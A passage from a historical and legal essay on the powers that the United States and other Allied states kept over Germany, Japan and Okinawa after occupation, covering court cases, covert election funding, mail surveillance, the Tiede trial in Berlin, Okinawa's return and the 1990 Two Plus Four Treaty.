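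In 2019, a higher administrative court in Münster ruled partly in the relatives' favor and told the government to look into the strikes and, if necessary, press Washington to comply with international law. The Federal Administrative Court overturned that decision in 2020. On 15 July 2025, the Federal Constitutional Court also ruled against the relatives. It found that Germany had not broken international law by failing to monitor the strikes strictly or prevent them (Jones, 2025, *Court rejects German responsibility in Yemen drone case*).

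But the court accepted that Germany has a general duty to protect basic human rights and the core rules of the law of war, which can extend to foreigners abroad. The duty becomes a specific obligation only if there is a serious danger of systematic violations of international law and a "sufficient connection" to German state authority, a phrase quoted in the Associated Press' *Top German court rejects case over U.S. drone strikes in Yemen* (2025). The judges found no such danger here, and they gave the government considerable room to decide whether the American legal position was defensible.

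ECCHR, a human rights organisation that supported the relatives, criticised the court in *No responsibility, no consequences* (2025) for finding no obligation to act even though nobody disputes Ramstein's central role in the strikes. Verfassungsblog's legal commentary *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025) gives the ruling more credit, because the court recognised for the first time that the duty could apply when the victims and the danger were both abroad and another state caused the danger. But the commentary also criticises the judges for leaving the government to interpret the law with too little control.

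That complaint is fair, but the German position is still better than the Japanese one of 1959. Germany now has a legal test that a future plaintiff could meet with evidence of repeated unlawful strikes. However, the plaintiff would need facts about secret operations that only the Americans, and perhaps the German government, have. A host that wants its courts to enforce limits on retained forces has to give the courts access to such evidence.

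### Who refused in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in 2026 has tested these arrangements again. The American effort has relied heavily on European bases and permission to fly over allied territory, according to *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

Spain refused to let the United States use Morón, an air base near Seville, for long-range bomber missions against Iran, according to *U.S. Expanding B-52 Bomber Capacity At Moron Air Base In Spain* (Altman and Trevithick, 2026). The United States got its bases in Spain through a 1953 bargain with the dictator Francisco Franco, not through an occupation. Under the current agreement, from 1988, it needs Spanish permission for uses outside the agreed purposes. Japan thought it had obtained a similar right in 1960, but the Spanish government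 used its right openly and accepted the quarrel that followed.

Italy kept its bases open for routine and logistical flights, but Italian newspapers reported in March that the government had refused to let some American aircraft bound for the Middle East land at Sigonella, in Sicily, because the United States had not asked in time. Germany let American forces continue to use Ramstein and other bases, although Chancellor Friedrich Merz became openly critical of how the war was going.

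Japan's rule was less useful in this war than Spain's. Marines and an assault ship based in Japan left for the Middle East in March. The Americans did not have to consult Tokyo, because the 1960 arrangements exempt transfers out of the country and the forces would go into combat thousands of miles away. The Japanese government could have objected, but it had no agreed right to stop the forces from leaving.

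Spain's refusal did not stop the bombing of Iran, because the Americans could fly from elsewhere. A single host could keep its own territory out of an operation, which is most of what the Japanese protesters of 1960 wanted, but it could prevent the operation only if the holder had no other base to use.

### The 5,000 troops in Germany

The United States reacted first against Germany, which had not refused. At the end of April 2026, Merz said that Iran's leaders had humiliated the United States in negotiations. President Donald Trump announced that he was considering withdrawing troops from Germany, and on 1 May the Pentagon said that 5,000 would leave within six to twelve months. Trump then said the cut would be much larger. *Misguided and Misunderstood* (Friedman and Graefrath, 2026) and *Donald Trump wollte 5000 US-Soldaten aus Vilseck abziehen* (Walsroder Zeitung, 2026) both trace the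 announcement to Merz's remark.

So it looks like a penalty for criticism rather than for denying the use of a base. The two are hard to separate completely, because Trump was also angry at European allies for not helping with the war and had talked about punishing Spain in particular. But if refusal had been the main reason, Spain would have been the obvious first target. Instead, in August the Americans were expanding Morón's capacity for B-52 bombers. Military construction takes years to plan, so the expansion was hardly a reward, but it suggests that the air force still valued the base even though Spain had just shown that it might not be available in a war.

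The 2nd Cavalry Regiment, based at Vilseck in Bavaria, was expected to leave Germany. American troops have been in the town since the end of the Second World War. In September, Walsroder Zeitung reported that there were no concrete preparations for a move and that the regiment knew nothing about one. Between 300 and 500 soldiers were rotating in and out, as normal.

The planned cut had meanwhile become part of a larger review. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the six-month review in June, in a speech covered by CBS News' *Hegseth announces review of U.S. forces in Europe, blasts "shameful" NATO allies* (2026). By September the Pentagon was considering withdrawing 25,000 to 40,000 troops, mainly from Germany, Italy and Spain, according to American reports cited in Stuttgarter Zeitung's *USA könnten Zehntausende Soldaten aus Europa abziehen* (2026). In mid-November allies expected a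 cut of only about 5,000, mostly from Germany, out of roughly 80,000 troops in Europe.

The Straits Times gives two reasons for the smaller number. The administration was pleased that allies were spending more on defence, and Pentagon leaders had realised how much they needed forces in Europe for operations in the Middle East. The British defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said in October that "the US is in Europe because it benefits the US". Hosts therefore have some protection against retaliation as long as the holder needs their bases and could not easily replace them.

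American law was also an obstacle to withdrawal. In 2025 Congress barred the Pentagon from going below 76,000 troops in Europe, or giving up bases there, unless it first consulted allies and analysed the risks. A cut of 5,000 would bring the total close to that limit or slightly below it. The 1960 arrangements with Japan require no consultation about withdrawals, so in this respect Congress gave hosts in Europe more protection than Japan got from its treaty with the United States.

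The decision was delayed again at the end of November. dpa-AFX's *Berichte* (2026) cites reports that the review needed more time, and Коммерсантъ's *Rapporteur* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of reporting by the outlet Rapporteur, puts the announcement in 2027. The earliest date for the original withdrawal, 1 November, had already passed. Friedman and Graefrath had predicted something like this in July. They want the United States to leave Europe, and they complain that Trump threatens to leave only to get spending pledges.

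Such a threat works only on a host that wants the troops to stay. Vilseck's mayor called the possible loss of the regiment a drama for the whole region, while many Okinawans have asked for fewer American troops for decades. In the 1950s the occupiers could withhold sovereignty from a government that refused their terms. Now the United States can threaten to take away protection and local income. This pressure is much weaker, but no rule about the use of bases prevents it. The Pentagon's review may yet link this pressure more directly to the use of bases, since it included questionnaires to allies about the conditions on which American forces may use their bases and airspace.

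## Keeping retained power out of domestic politics

The United States and its allies also used their position to influence politics and policing inside the host countries. Much of this was secret, but the host governments often knew and sometimes asked for it. Their opponents and ordinary residents therefore needed protection more than the governments did.

### Money for Japanese conservatives

Before the Japanese lower-house elections of May 1958, the Eisenhower administration authorised the CIA to give money and electoral advice to a few pro-American conservative candidates. According to an editorial note by the Office of the Historian, the administration feared that gains by the left would strengthen neutralism and eventually lead to a leftist government. The CIA told the candidates only that the support came from American businessmen. The payments continued in later campaigns.

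In 1959 the administration approved a second programme, to split the moderates from the rest of the left-wing opposition. It cost $75,000 in 1960. Moderate Socialists formed their own party that January, but they had quarrelled with the Socialist Party's left wing for years, so it is hard to tell how much the money mattered.

By 1964 officials in the Johnson administration thought that Japanese politics was stable enough to do without the subsidies, and that they were no longer worth the risk of exposure. They ended the payments to parties early that year. A larger programme of propaganda and "social action" against the extreme left continued until Johnson left office, and cost $450,000 in 1964. These operations were officially authorised. According to the State Department, a high-level board called the 303 Committee reviewed and approved covert action for the whole government.

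Retired officials told the New York Times in 1994 that the CIA had made the payments. Alfred Ulmer, who ran the CIA's Far East operations from 1955 to 1958, said "We financed them", referring to the Liberal Democratic Party, in a passage reposted by Pearls and Irritations. The party governed Japan from its founding in 1955 until 1993. Ulmer said the CIA had also used the money to recruit informers in the party from its earliest days, which would mean the payments began up to three years earlier than in the official account.

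The State Department acknowledged the programmes on 18 July 2006, in a volume of its Foreign Relations series that the Federation of American Scientists covered in *U.S. Covert Action in Japan in the 1960s Disclosed* (2006). According to the History News Network, the volume had been nearly ready for more than seven years, but intelligence screeners would not release a handful of documents on covert operations. The department published it without them, so the acknowledgement is a short summary that outsiders can't check against the records. In the companion volume on Korea, the State Department's *Memorandum Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, from the Japan files of 1964 and 1965, contains only a heading and a note that two pages remain secret.

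The money probably did not decide who governed Japan, since the conservatives won about 58 percent of the vote in 1958. But some of the recipients presumably voted on the 1960 security treaty with the United States without knowing that the US government had helped pay for their campaigns.

The CIA did not need bases to finance foreign parties, and had done so in Italy in 1948, after the American occupation troops had left. But the bases in Japan gave Washington a strong reason to care who won Japanese elections, and would have even if the treaty had given the United States no power over Japan's internal affairs.

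### A plan for the Okinawan elections

In mid-1965 the American ambassador in Tokyo, Edwin Reischauer, warned Secretary of State Dean Rusk that time was running out for the United States on Okinawa, according to Colm and colleagues. A record of a meeting that July, declassified decades later, shows him discussing with army officials how to get money to friendly candidates before the island's legislative elections in November. He preferred to send it through Japan's Liberal Democrats, who were planning to help the same candidates anyway. Okinawa was small, and people would soon have found out about direct American payments.

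It is still unclear how much American money reached Okinawan candidates. The High Commissioner could already veto any law the legislature passed, but Senaga's removal as mayor of Naha had shown how badly open interference could backfire. Secret money must have looked like a safer way to get a friendly legislature.

In September 1966, senior officials in Washington agreed that Okinawans should have more autonomy. They also told the ambassador and the High Commissioner to report every six months on the pressure for return to Japan and the measures taken to contain it. Almost all Okinawans wanted to rejoin Japan, so the administration was trying to contain the main political demand of the people it governed. Yara's election two years later showed that this had failed.

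### Opening West German mail

Article 10 of West Germany's Basic Law protects the privacy of mail and telephone calls. Until 1968, no West German law let the country's intelligence services override this protection. But the Three Powers had kept their right to protect their troops, and they used it to open letters and listen to calls.

Josef Foschepoth, a historian at the University of Freiburg, used secret government files to reconstruct how the surveillance worked in *Überwachtes Deutschland* (2012). He found that Adenauer's government had agreed to it and that West German officials helped carry it out. Much of the mail they intercepted was communist propaganda from East Germany.

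Part of the story had come out in 1963, when Werner Pätsch, an employee of the domestic intelligence service, revealed that his office was getting the Allies to tap telephones that it could not legally tap itself. The interior minister, Hermann Höcherl, replied that his officials could not go around all day with the Basic Law under their arms. The Allies had kept their wiretapping power to protect their troops, and the West German government was using it to get around its own constitution.

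In 1968 the West German parliament gave the country's own services the power to intercept mail and calls, and the Allied right lapsed, as the treaty had promised. But that autumn Bonn signed secret administrative agreements with the United States and Britain, followed by one with France in 1969. These let the Allies ask the West German services to intercept communications if the security of Allied troops required it, and the services would pass on what they found. This was an improvement, because German officials had to apply German law to each request, but the public did not know the Allies could make such requests.

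Foschepoth also pointed to an October 1954 letter in which Adenauer confirmed that an Allied commander could take immediate protective measures if his forces were in imminent danger. The negotiators had just removed a similar clause from the treaty. The West German government repeated the assurance in May 1968. The assurance may cover only ordinary self-defence, but Foschepoth saw it as a continuing basis for intelligence work.

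The administrative agreements stayed in force for almost 23 years after German reunification. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the scale of American electronic surveillance. Germany ended the agreements with the United States and Britain on 2 August and the one with France on 6 August. The German government said that nobody had used them since 1990. If so, the Allies lost little. Foschepoth thought the cancellation changed little, because another treaty still required German and Allied services to cooperate closely and share information.

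The US Army also watched American critics in Germany. In *Berlin Democratic Club v. Rumsfeld* (Jones, 1976), American residents alleged that the army had tapped their telephones, infiltrated their meetings and kept blacklists that led some of them to lose their jobs. One plaintiff was a club that had supported George McGovern for president in 1972 and the impeachment proceedings against Nixon. Another group gave legal aid to soldiers. Some of the army's first factual statements to the court were inaccurate. The judge held that the Americans could challenge such conduct, but he dismissed the Austrian journalist Tomi Schwaetzer's claim, reasoning that a foreigner harmed abroad could turn to the law of his own country. That remedy would have been little help in West Berlin, where German courts could not hear a case against the Allied forces without Allied consent.

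### The hijacking trial in Berlin

Detlef Tiede, a waiter from East Berlin, had planned to escape through Poland on forged papers with his friend Ingrid Ruske and her twelve-year-old daughter. When that plan failed, he and Ruske bought a starting pistol at a flea market, according to *Mitwirkung deutscher Geschworener an der Ausübung amerikanischer Besatzungsgerichtsbarkeit in Berlin* (Forch, 1980). On 30 August 1978 Tiede threatened a stewardess with it on a Polish airliner bound for East Berlin and made the captain land at Tempelhof, an American air base in West Berlin. Six other passengers also chose to stay in the West. An American colonel welcomed Tiede to "free West Berlin", according to *The price of freedom* (Marston, 1979), and the Americans then held him for two months without charge.

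West Germany had signed a convention that required it to prosecute or extradite hijackers, but its government did not want to put a German on trial for escaping from the East. Herbert Stern, the judge, later told Fong (*US Judgment in Berlin*, 2008) that the West Germans had begged the Americans to take the case and had agreed to pay the costs. On 1 November the American commandant withdrew the case from the German courts. The French had done the same with a similar hijacking in their sector in 1969.

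The case went to the United States Court for Berlin, which was established in 1955 but had never sat. It had very little independence. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *U.S. Court for Berlin, 1955-1990*, the American ambassador in Bonn appointed the judges, could dismiss them at any time and could change any verdict or sentence. The first judge adopted the usual American rules of criminal procedure but left out juries. Stern, a federal judge from New Jersey, took over in January 1979, and the defendants asked him for a jury.

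The prosecutors in *United States v. Tiede* argued that a jury was impractical in Berlin, but their main claim was much broader. They said that the United States governed its sector by conquest and that the Constitution did not apply there (Stern 1979). In their view, the defendants had only the rights that Secretary of State Cyrus Vance chose to give them, and the judge had to accept Vance's decision against a jury as a matter of foreign policy.

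Stern questioned the American attorney, Andre Surena, about this claim on 13 March. Surena agreed that nobody had a right to due process in the court, and that American defendants would be in essentially the same position. He suggested that there might be "a difference between having those powers and purporting to exercise them". Stern rejected the distinction because officials with such powers could use them whenever they liked. He asked what would stop them from arresting someone off the street and passing sentence before the trial. Surena said that the court's history and jurisprudence would stop them, but the court had never tried anyone.

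Stern ruled the next day that the defendants were entitled to a jury. He reasoned that American officials get all their authority from the Constitution and are bound by it everywhere. He held that a judge had to decide what the Constitution required, and that a government that set up a court had to come before it "as a litigant and not as a commander". He pointed out that the prosecutors' theory would leave the roughly 1.2 million people in the American sector without constitutional protection against the occupation authorities.

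On the right to a jury, Stern relied on Supreme Court decisions that treated it as fundamental. He also cited two cases from Okinawa, in which a federal court in Washington had overturned American civilians' convictions in 1962 and 1963 because they had been tried without a jury. He accepted that a wartime occupation might be different. But the prosecutors maintained that the United States was in Berlin to protect the city's people, and Stern held that this role gave it no licence to abuse them.

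Legal scholars disagreed about the ruling. McCauliff (1980), in *The Reach of the Constitution*, welcomed it because it grounded the limits on power in the duties of American officials, regardless of whom they affected. Forch thought the Constitution did not require a jury and that Stern had unnecessarily cast doubt on the nature of the occupation. Forch may have been right about the jury, but once the prosecutors claimed unlimited power over the defendants, Stern could hardly have avoided the larger question.

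The court summoned 500 Berliners to find a jury of twelve. Stern excluded Ruske's confession, and the prosecutors dropped the case against her. On 26 May the jury convicted Tiede of taking a hostage and acquitted him of the other charges. Two days later Stern sentenced him to time served, about nine months. Stern told Fong he had been unwilling to hand Tiede over to an occupying power that thought it could do anything to anybody. That is an odd reason for a sentence, but understandable given the prosecutors' arguments.

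The ambassador, Walter Stoessel, ended Stern's appointment the day after the sentence, and the court never sat again. Like Tiede, Rosemarie Dostal had turned to the court. She and other residents objected to a housing project for American troops on Düppel Field, an open area in the city. They first went to a German court, but the Americans refused to let it hear the case. When Dostal then tried Stern's court, Stoessel told the judge that he had no jurisdiction.

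The residents finally sued in Washington and lost, by which time the project was complete. Nichols (1981), in *Dostal v. Haig*, was willing to assume that the Bill of Rights applied in Berlin. But he held that it did not entitle the residents to a court, because they had no property or personal liberty at stake and foreign forces normally have immunity from local courts. The residents could not challenge a zoning decision in any court, although a hijacker had earlier won a jury trial.

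### The letters that chancellors signed

Egon Bahr, Willy Brandt's closest adviser, wrote in *Die Zeit* in 2009 that shortly after Brandt became chancellor in 1969, an official brought him three letters to sign, one for each of the three Western ambassadors. The letters confirmed the reservations that the military governors had made when they approved the Basic Law in May 1949. By Bahr's account, Brandt was angry that anyone would ask an elected chancellor to sign what he saw as a declaration of submission. He signed after hearing that Adenauer and the next two chancellors had done so.

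Bahr was in a good position to know, but he was recalling a conversation from forty years earlier. Even if every detail is right, the letters gave the Allies no new powers, and the reservations, mainly about Berlin, had been public since 1949. The secrecy is more troubling, because voters did not know that their chancellor had to make this promise.

People often confuse Bahr's account with the "chancellor file", a conspiracy theory based on a forged West German intelligence letter. The letter describes a secret treaty of 21 May 1949 that supposedly gave the Allies control of the German media until 2099 and required every new chancellor to sign a special file. Gerd-Helmut Komossa, a former head of West German military counter-intelligence, gave the story some credibility by repeating it in a 2007 book. But West Germany had no government in May 1949 that could have signed such a treaty, and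 Adenauer did not become chancellor until September. Bahr described letters about known reservations on Berlin and did not support the claims about the media.

### What the Allies left alone

West German voters put Brandt in power, and he then did much of what the Allies had feared from Schumacher in 1951, negotiating with Moscow, Warsaw and East Berlin. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger distrusted this policy and could have argued that it threatened Allied rights over Germany as a whole. The Three Powers instead accepted Brandt's treaties once he had confirmed that those rights were unaffected, and they made their own agreement with Moscow on Berlin in 1971. This is probably the best evidence of restraint, because the Allies had both a motive and a legal argument for interfering.

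They were restrained in other cases too. The Greens entered the West German parliament in 1983 while campaigning against new American missiles, and the Allies did not try to keep them out. American troops did not intervene under the riot clause in Japan's 1951 treaty, even during the huge protests of June 1960. In Okinawa, the High Commissioner let Yara take office. Stern himself described West Berlin as a democratic city under a minimum of Allied control, and the Americans had gone almost 24 years without using their court there.

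Japan is a weaker test than West Germany. The Liberal Democrats won every national election while the CIA was paying them, so Washington never had to decide how to treat a Socialist government that wanted the bases closed. US officials ended the subsidies when they thought the conservatives were safe, so ending them does not show what those officials would have done if the left had been about to win.

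### Signs of hidden influence

An outsider usually can't see secret payments or wiretaps directly, but these cases suggest some things to look for:

- **The host gives the holder work that its own law makes difficult.** West German intelligence did this with telephone taps, and Bonn did it with Tiede's trial. The host's consent is no reassurance here, because avoiding its own rules is the reason for the arrangement.
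- **Someone loses a post, or the rules change, soon after a decision the holder disliked.** Stern lost his appointment within a day. In Naha the Americans changed the voting rule after Senaga's party had won enough seats to protect him.
- **The holder blocks even minor cases.** The housing dispute had little to do with the security of Berlin, so refusing to let any court hear it suggests that the Americans were protecting their immunity for its own sake.
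- **Parties cannot trace their donations to the original payer.** Asking the Japanese candidates would not have exposed the CIA, because they thought the money came from businessmen.
- **The holder's diplomats talk privately to judges about pending cases,** as the American ambassador did in the Sunagawa case.
- **Ministers will not state on the record that there are no unpublished side agreements.** A denial can be false, as Japanese ministers' answers about nuclear weapons were, but it gives later investigators something definite to check.

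None of these signs proves interference on its own. A clean recent record does not prove much either, because evidence of interference often takes decades to appear. Retired officials confirmed the CIA's payments at least 36 years after they began, and Foschepoth brought the 1968 agreements to wide attention 44 years after they were made.

Pätsch exposed the telephone taps while they were still going on, which gave the West German parliament a chance to respond. A court later convicted him of breaching official secrecy. A host that wants to learn about such influence in time to respond needs to protect people who expose it.

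## Ending the powers that were kept

By 1991 the occupiers had given up nearly all the legal powers they had kept in the 1950s. West German laws replaced the Allied emergency power in 1968, the United States returned Okinawa in 1972 after years of negotiation, and the Four Powers signed a treaty in 1990 ending their rights over Berlin and Germany as a whole.

| | Emergency power, 1968 | Okinawa, 1972 | Four Power rights, 1990 |
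|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | German authorities received similar powers under German law | Protest in Okinawa, and Japan's right to leave the security treaty from 1970 | East Germans voted for unification and Moscow agreed |
| Price | Emergency powers in the Basic Law | Money, and promises about the bases and textile exports | Fixed borders, a smaller army, limits on forces in the east, and money for Moscow |
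| What survived | Rights over Berlin and Germany as a whole, and secret agreements on surveillance | The bases | Western troops by German consent, and the limits in the east |

### The emergency laws of 1968

Under the 1955 treaty, the Three Powers' remaining rights to protect their troops would lapse once German authorities had similar powers. West Germany took thirteen years to meet this condition because it had to amend the Basic Law, which required two-thirds of the votes in both houses of parliament. The conservatives lacked the votes without the Social Democrats, who rejected several drafts. In December 1966 the two sides formed a coalition that held about nine-tenths of the seats in the Bundestag.

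The plan alarmed many West Germans. Germany's previous democratic constitution had let the president suspend civil rights by decree, and Hitler's government used that power in February 1933 to start arresting its opponents. Trade unions feared that a government would use emergency powers against strikes. Students and intellectuals also worried that the governing coalition was so large that it left no real opposition in parliament. On 11 May 1968 tens of thousands of people marched in Bonn, while the trade union federation held its own rally in Dortmund. The Bundestag passed the amendment on 30 May by 384 votes to 100, and more than fifty Social Democrats voted against their own government.

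Supporters of the laws pointed out that rejecting them would leave the powers with foreigners. This mattered less than it would have in 1952, because by then the Three Powers needed Bonn's agreement to use the powers they still held.

The long dispute improved the laws. Germany can enter a "state of defence" only if two-thirds of the Bundestag agrees, and parliament can end it at any time. The Federal Constitutional Court must be able to keep working. The government may not direct emergency measures against strikes, and the amendment gave Germans a right to resist anyone trying to overthrow the constitutional order if nothing else can stop them. No German government has ever declared a state of defence.

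The treaty had left open who would decide whether the German powers were similar enough to the Allied ones, and in practice the Allies decided. On 27 May, three days before the vote, the Three Powers declared that their rights would lapse when the laws took effect. This removed the risk that the Bundestag would pass the laws and the Allies would then find them inadequate. But the Bundestag was now voting on a text the Allies had already accepted, and members who wanted weaker powers would presumably have had to reopen the matter with three foreign governments.

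Most of the amendment took effect in June, and a separate law on intercepting mail and calls followed on 1 November. The law replaced court review with review by a commission that members of parliament appointed. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld this change in 1970, but three of the eight judges dissented. For people whose letters were opened, the main change was that German services now opened them under a published law. The secret agreements of 1968 and 1969 still let the Allies ask for the results of the interceptions, and Allied rights over Berlin and Germany as a whole continued.

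### The islands that came back first

The United States returned the Japanese islands it held roughly in order, starting with those it needed least. It returned the Amami islands, which had no large bases, in 1953. Two years earlier, nearly all residents aged 14 or over had signed a petition for the islands' return. Okinawans petitioned too, but the United States kept Okinawa longer because it had airfields there.

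The United States returned the Bonin and Volcano islands, which include Iwo Jima, to Japan on 26 June 1968, keeping only sites for radio navigation stations. Japan had evacuated about 7,000 people from the Bonins in 1944, and the US Navy later let only a small number of islanders of Western descent go home.

President Johnson and Prime Minister Sato had announced this return when they met in November 1967, and Sato hoped to agree on a date for Okinawa within a few years. Paul Stahnke, who worked on Japan at the State Department, described the negotiations in an interview published by ADST, an oral history archive for diplomats. He said the Americans' "most important weapon" was refusing to schedule the visit Sato wanted until the two governments had agreed on the text of their announcement.

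The smaller returns gave Japan some evidence that its residual sovereignty had practical effect. But they were weak evidence that the United States would return Okinawa, because the smaller islands had little military value and the United States gave up almost nothing by returning them.

### Why the Americans agreed to return Okinawa

By the late 1960s American officials thought their position was deteriorating in both Okinawa and Japan. Okinawans elected Yara in November 1968, and nine days later a B-52 bomber crashed at Kadena. The officials also faced a deadline in 1970. Marshall Green, who chaired the American task force on the return, told ADST's interviewer that Japan might not renew the security treaty that year if the talks failed. The treaty did not need renewal, but from June 1970 Japan could give notice to end it, and that possibility seems to have helped Japan get Okinawa back.

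The harder negotiations were among the American State, Defense and Treasury departments. Charles Schmitz, then at the embassy in Tokyo, remembered seemingly endless arguments with Americans who thought it a terrible mistake to give back an island their soldiers had died for. According to Stahnke, neither Congress nor the Defense Department would have accepted a return without the bases. The United States therefore ended up with bases under Japanese sovereignty, roughly as Acheson had proposed in 1950, after governing the island for more than twenty years in between.

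Nixon and Sato announced the return of Okinawa in their communiqué of November 1969. Sato's concessions included his public statements about Korea and Taiwan and the secret minute on nuclear weapons. Green also recalled an understanding that Japan would restrain its textile exports, because members of Congress from the southern states were pressing Nixon to protect their mills. Sato could not deliver the export limits quickly, and the dispute lasted until the autumn of 1971. Textiles had nothing to do with the security reasons for ruling Okinawa. A holder that can choose when to return something can also demand unrelated concessions in exchange, which is a good argument for fixing the conditions of return at the start.

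The two governments took until 1972 to settle the details. Schmitz guessed there were about a thousand, including the future of American businesses, a Voice of America radio station and military operations that the rules for mainland bases would not have allowed. The governments signed the agreement in Washington and Tokyo on 17 June 1971.

The nuclear weapons nearly caused trouble in the US Senate. Holsey Handyside, another State Department official, recalled Senator Stuart Symington saying that the Senate could not be expected to approve the agreement until it knew where the weapons would go. Four days before the Secretary of State was due to testify, the State and Defense departments were still deadlocked. General Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, then called them together and told them their job was to get the president his treaty. The Senate approved the agreement that November by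 84 votes to 6.

Okinawans had less influence over the agreement. They could elect members of the Diet only from 1970, and one of those they elected was Senaga, whom the Americans had removed as mayor of Naha. On 17 November 1971 the governing party forced the agreement through a committee of the lower house before the Okinawan members could ask their questions. Yara flew to Tokyo that day with a petition for fewer bases, but the vote was over by the time he arrived.

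### What Japan paid

Under the agreement, Japan paid the United States $320 million over five years. The Japanese government said $175 million was for property such as the electricity and water systems, and most of the rest covered the removal of nuclear weapons and severance pay for base workers. Green thought Japan had paid "fairly handsomely". Okinawans might have disagreed, since the Americans had built some of this property on land they took by force.

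Under the agreement, the United States would also compensate certain landowners for the cost of restoring their land. The two governments had secretly agreed that Japan would supply the money, about $4 million. The American government could then tell Congress that the return would cost nothing extra, while the Japanese government told the Diet that the Americans were paying.

A newspaper reporter, Takichi Nishiyama, got foreign ministry telegrams about this from a secretary at the ministry, and an opposition member used them in the Diet in March 1972. The police arrested Nishiyama and the secretary, and the courts eventually convicted both. Japanese governments denied the arrangement for decades, even after researchers found American records of it. Bunroku Yoshino, who had led the talks for the foreign ministry, confirmed it in 2006, and the 2010 panel on secret agreements accepted that it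 existed.

A less famous arrangement was worth much more. Okinawans had used American dollars since 1958, and Japan would collect those dollars when it exchanged them for yen. Schmitz recalled that the Nixon administration feared this would add to foreign claims on the United States, whose balance of payments was already weak. Under a confidential memorandum of December 1969, Japan agreed to keep at least $60 million in an interest-free account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for 25 years. The United States gained the interest Japan gave up, and neither legislature saw this cost in the published agreement. Japan's finance ministry confirmed in 2010 that the account had existed.

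Okinawa's return to Japan on 15 May 1972 ended American government there, but most of the bases stayed. The High Commissioner left, his veto ended, and the Japanese constitution applied for the first time since the war. From then on the Americans also had to follow the 1960 rules on consultation, at least in form.

### The settlement of 1990

The 1955 treaty named no event that would end the Four Powers' rights over Germany as a whole. Frowein argues that these rights had always depended on the German question being open. The Three Powers had promised in the same treaty to work for a reunified and democratic Germany, so in his view they were formally obliged to consent once reunification became possible. East Germans made it possible with their revolution of November 1989 and the free election of March 1990, in which parties that wanted unification won about 85 percent of the vote. Margaret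 Thatcher, the British prime minister, wanted to slow reunification, but Britain had signed the promise and the Americans intended to keep it.

Moscow had made no such promise and still had about 340,000 soldiers in East Germany, so it could ask for more. Bonn agreed to give it 12 billion marks and lend it another 3 billion interest-free, to help pay for the soldiers' remaining stay, their journey home and their housing in the Soviet Union.

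The two German states and the Four Powers signed the treaty in Moscow on 12 September 1990. People usually call it the Two Plus Four Treaty. *Documents Relating to Germany's Unification* (1991) reproduces the text, which ended the rights of all four over Berlin and Germany as a whole and gave the united country "full sovereignty over its internal and external affairs". Germany accepted several conditions:

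- It confirmed its existing borders, gave up all territorial claims and agreed to sign a separate treaty with Poland about their common border.
- It repeated its promise not to make, own or control nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.
- It would cut its armed forces to 370,000 within three to four years of the start of a wider European arms agreement. West Germany alone then had nearly half a million.
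- Soviet troops would leave by the end of 1994. Until then, Germany could station only units outside NATO's command structure in the former East Germany.
- After that, German NATO units could move in, but without nuclear weapon carriers. Foreign troops and nuclear weapons could never be stationed or deployed there.

In return, Moscow accepted that Germany could choose its own alliances, which meant staying in NATO.

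The drafters worded the ceiling on German forces so that Germany could present the cut as its own contribution to European disarmament, although Moscow would hardly have signed without it. West Germany had announced the number at arms talks in Vienna two weeks before the treaty was signed. The treaty quotes this announcement, and the Four Powers merely take note of it. The ceiling has caused little difficulty since. Under plans from 2025, Germany would stay below it, with about 260,000 active soldiers by 2035.

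The rule on foreign troops in the east was harder to settle, because the British wanted NATO allies to be able to exercise there. In a minute attached to the treaty, the parties left it to the German government to decide, reasonably and responsibly, what "deployed" meant. This let the country under the restriction interpret at least one word of it, whereas in the 1950s the Three Powers had kept every court from ruling on what their rights meant.

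In October 2024 Germany opened a naval headquarters in Rostock, on its eastern coast, with officers from other NATO countries. Russia summoned the German ambassador and accused Germany of breaking the treaty. Germany replied that the headquarters was German and that the foreign officers were only on its staff. Moscow lost its right to govern any part of Germany in 1991, but it can still cite the treaty to object to what Germany does there.

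### Suspending the rights before the treaty took effect

The treaty could not enter into force until all the parties had ratified it, but Germany was going to unite on 3 October 1990. The four foreign ministers declared in New York on 1 October that they were suspending their rights from the moment of unification, so that Germany would not unite under Four Power authority.

This precaution proved useful. The United States ratified the treaty on 25 October and Britain on 16 November, but France waited until February 1991 and the Soviet Union until 15 March. The delay could have become serious, because many Soviet officers and members of parliament were attacking the terms.

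Frowein thinks the rights would not have revived if Moscow had refused to ratify the treaty. All four powers had agreed to unification and had written in the treaty that their rights thereby lost their function, so none could later claim the opposite. This legal argument is persuasive, but the declaration suspended the rights only "pending the entry into force" of the treaty, and a Soviet government that wanted a quarrel could have pointed to those words. It would still have had to take back powers over a country of 80 million people that was already governing itself. Suspension thus put the practical burden on whoever wanted to restore the rights, and anyone ending a retained power that several holders share should consider suspending it before the formal end takes effect.

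A few things survived the treaty. Germany and the Three Powers ended the 1955 convention on their relations but kept parts of another agreement from that time, mostly so that the occupiers' past laws and decisions would remain valid. Frowein also thinks the Four Powers could still claim a say if Germany and a neighbour agreed to radically change their border, because the treaty calls the existing borders essential to peace in Europe. He does not think this applies to small adjustments.

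### Western troops on two years' notice

Since 1955, Western troops had been stationed in West Germany under a separate convention, which was due to expire when Germany got a peace settlement. The Two Plus Four Treaty closely resembled one, so the governments had to decide whether the troops would stay. In an exchange of notes on 25 September 1990, they kept the convention and added rights to end it. Any country with troops in Germany can withdraw from it with two years' notice, and Germany can end it for one or more of those countries on the same terms.

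Germany's right to end the stationing of foreign troops by giving notice changed the arrangement more than the treaty's sentence on full sovereignty did. The Three Powers had insisted for years that their right to station troops did not depend on German consent. From 1990 it plainly did, and Germany could send the Americans home while keeping the British. The notice period is too long for Germany to stop a particular mission this way, but short enough for one elected government to carry out a decision to remove the troops.

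A separate agreement covered Berlin. Soviet troops around the city had not yet left, so the West German government asked the Three Powers to keep forces there for a limited period. Those forces could not exceed their 12 September strength, and either side could end the arrangement with twelve months' notice. German authorities had primary responsibility for the city's security, and Germany paid most of the costs. The last Soviet-era troops left Germany on 31 August 1994, four months early. Germany held an official farewell ceremony for the Three Powers' forces in Berlin on 8 September.

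Germany also kept the right to request a review of the detailed rules on foreign forces, and the review had to begin within three months of the request. Germany used this right, and the revised rules of 1993 gave German law more force on the bases and German authorities more control over military exercises. American forces in the country have fallen from nearly 250,000 in 1989 to fewer than 40,000, mostly because the Cold War ended, not because of the notice clause.

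### Austria's full exit

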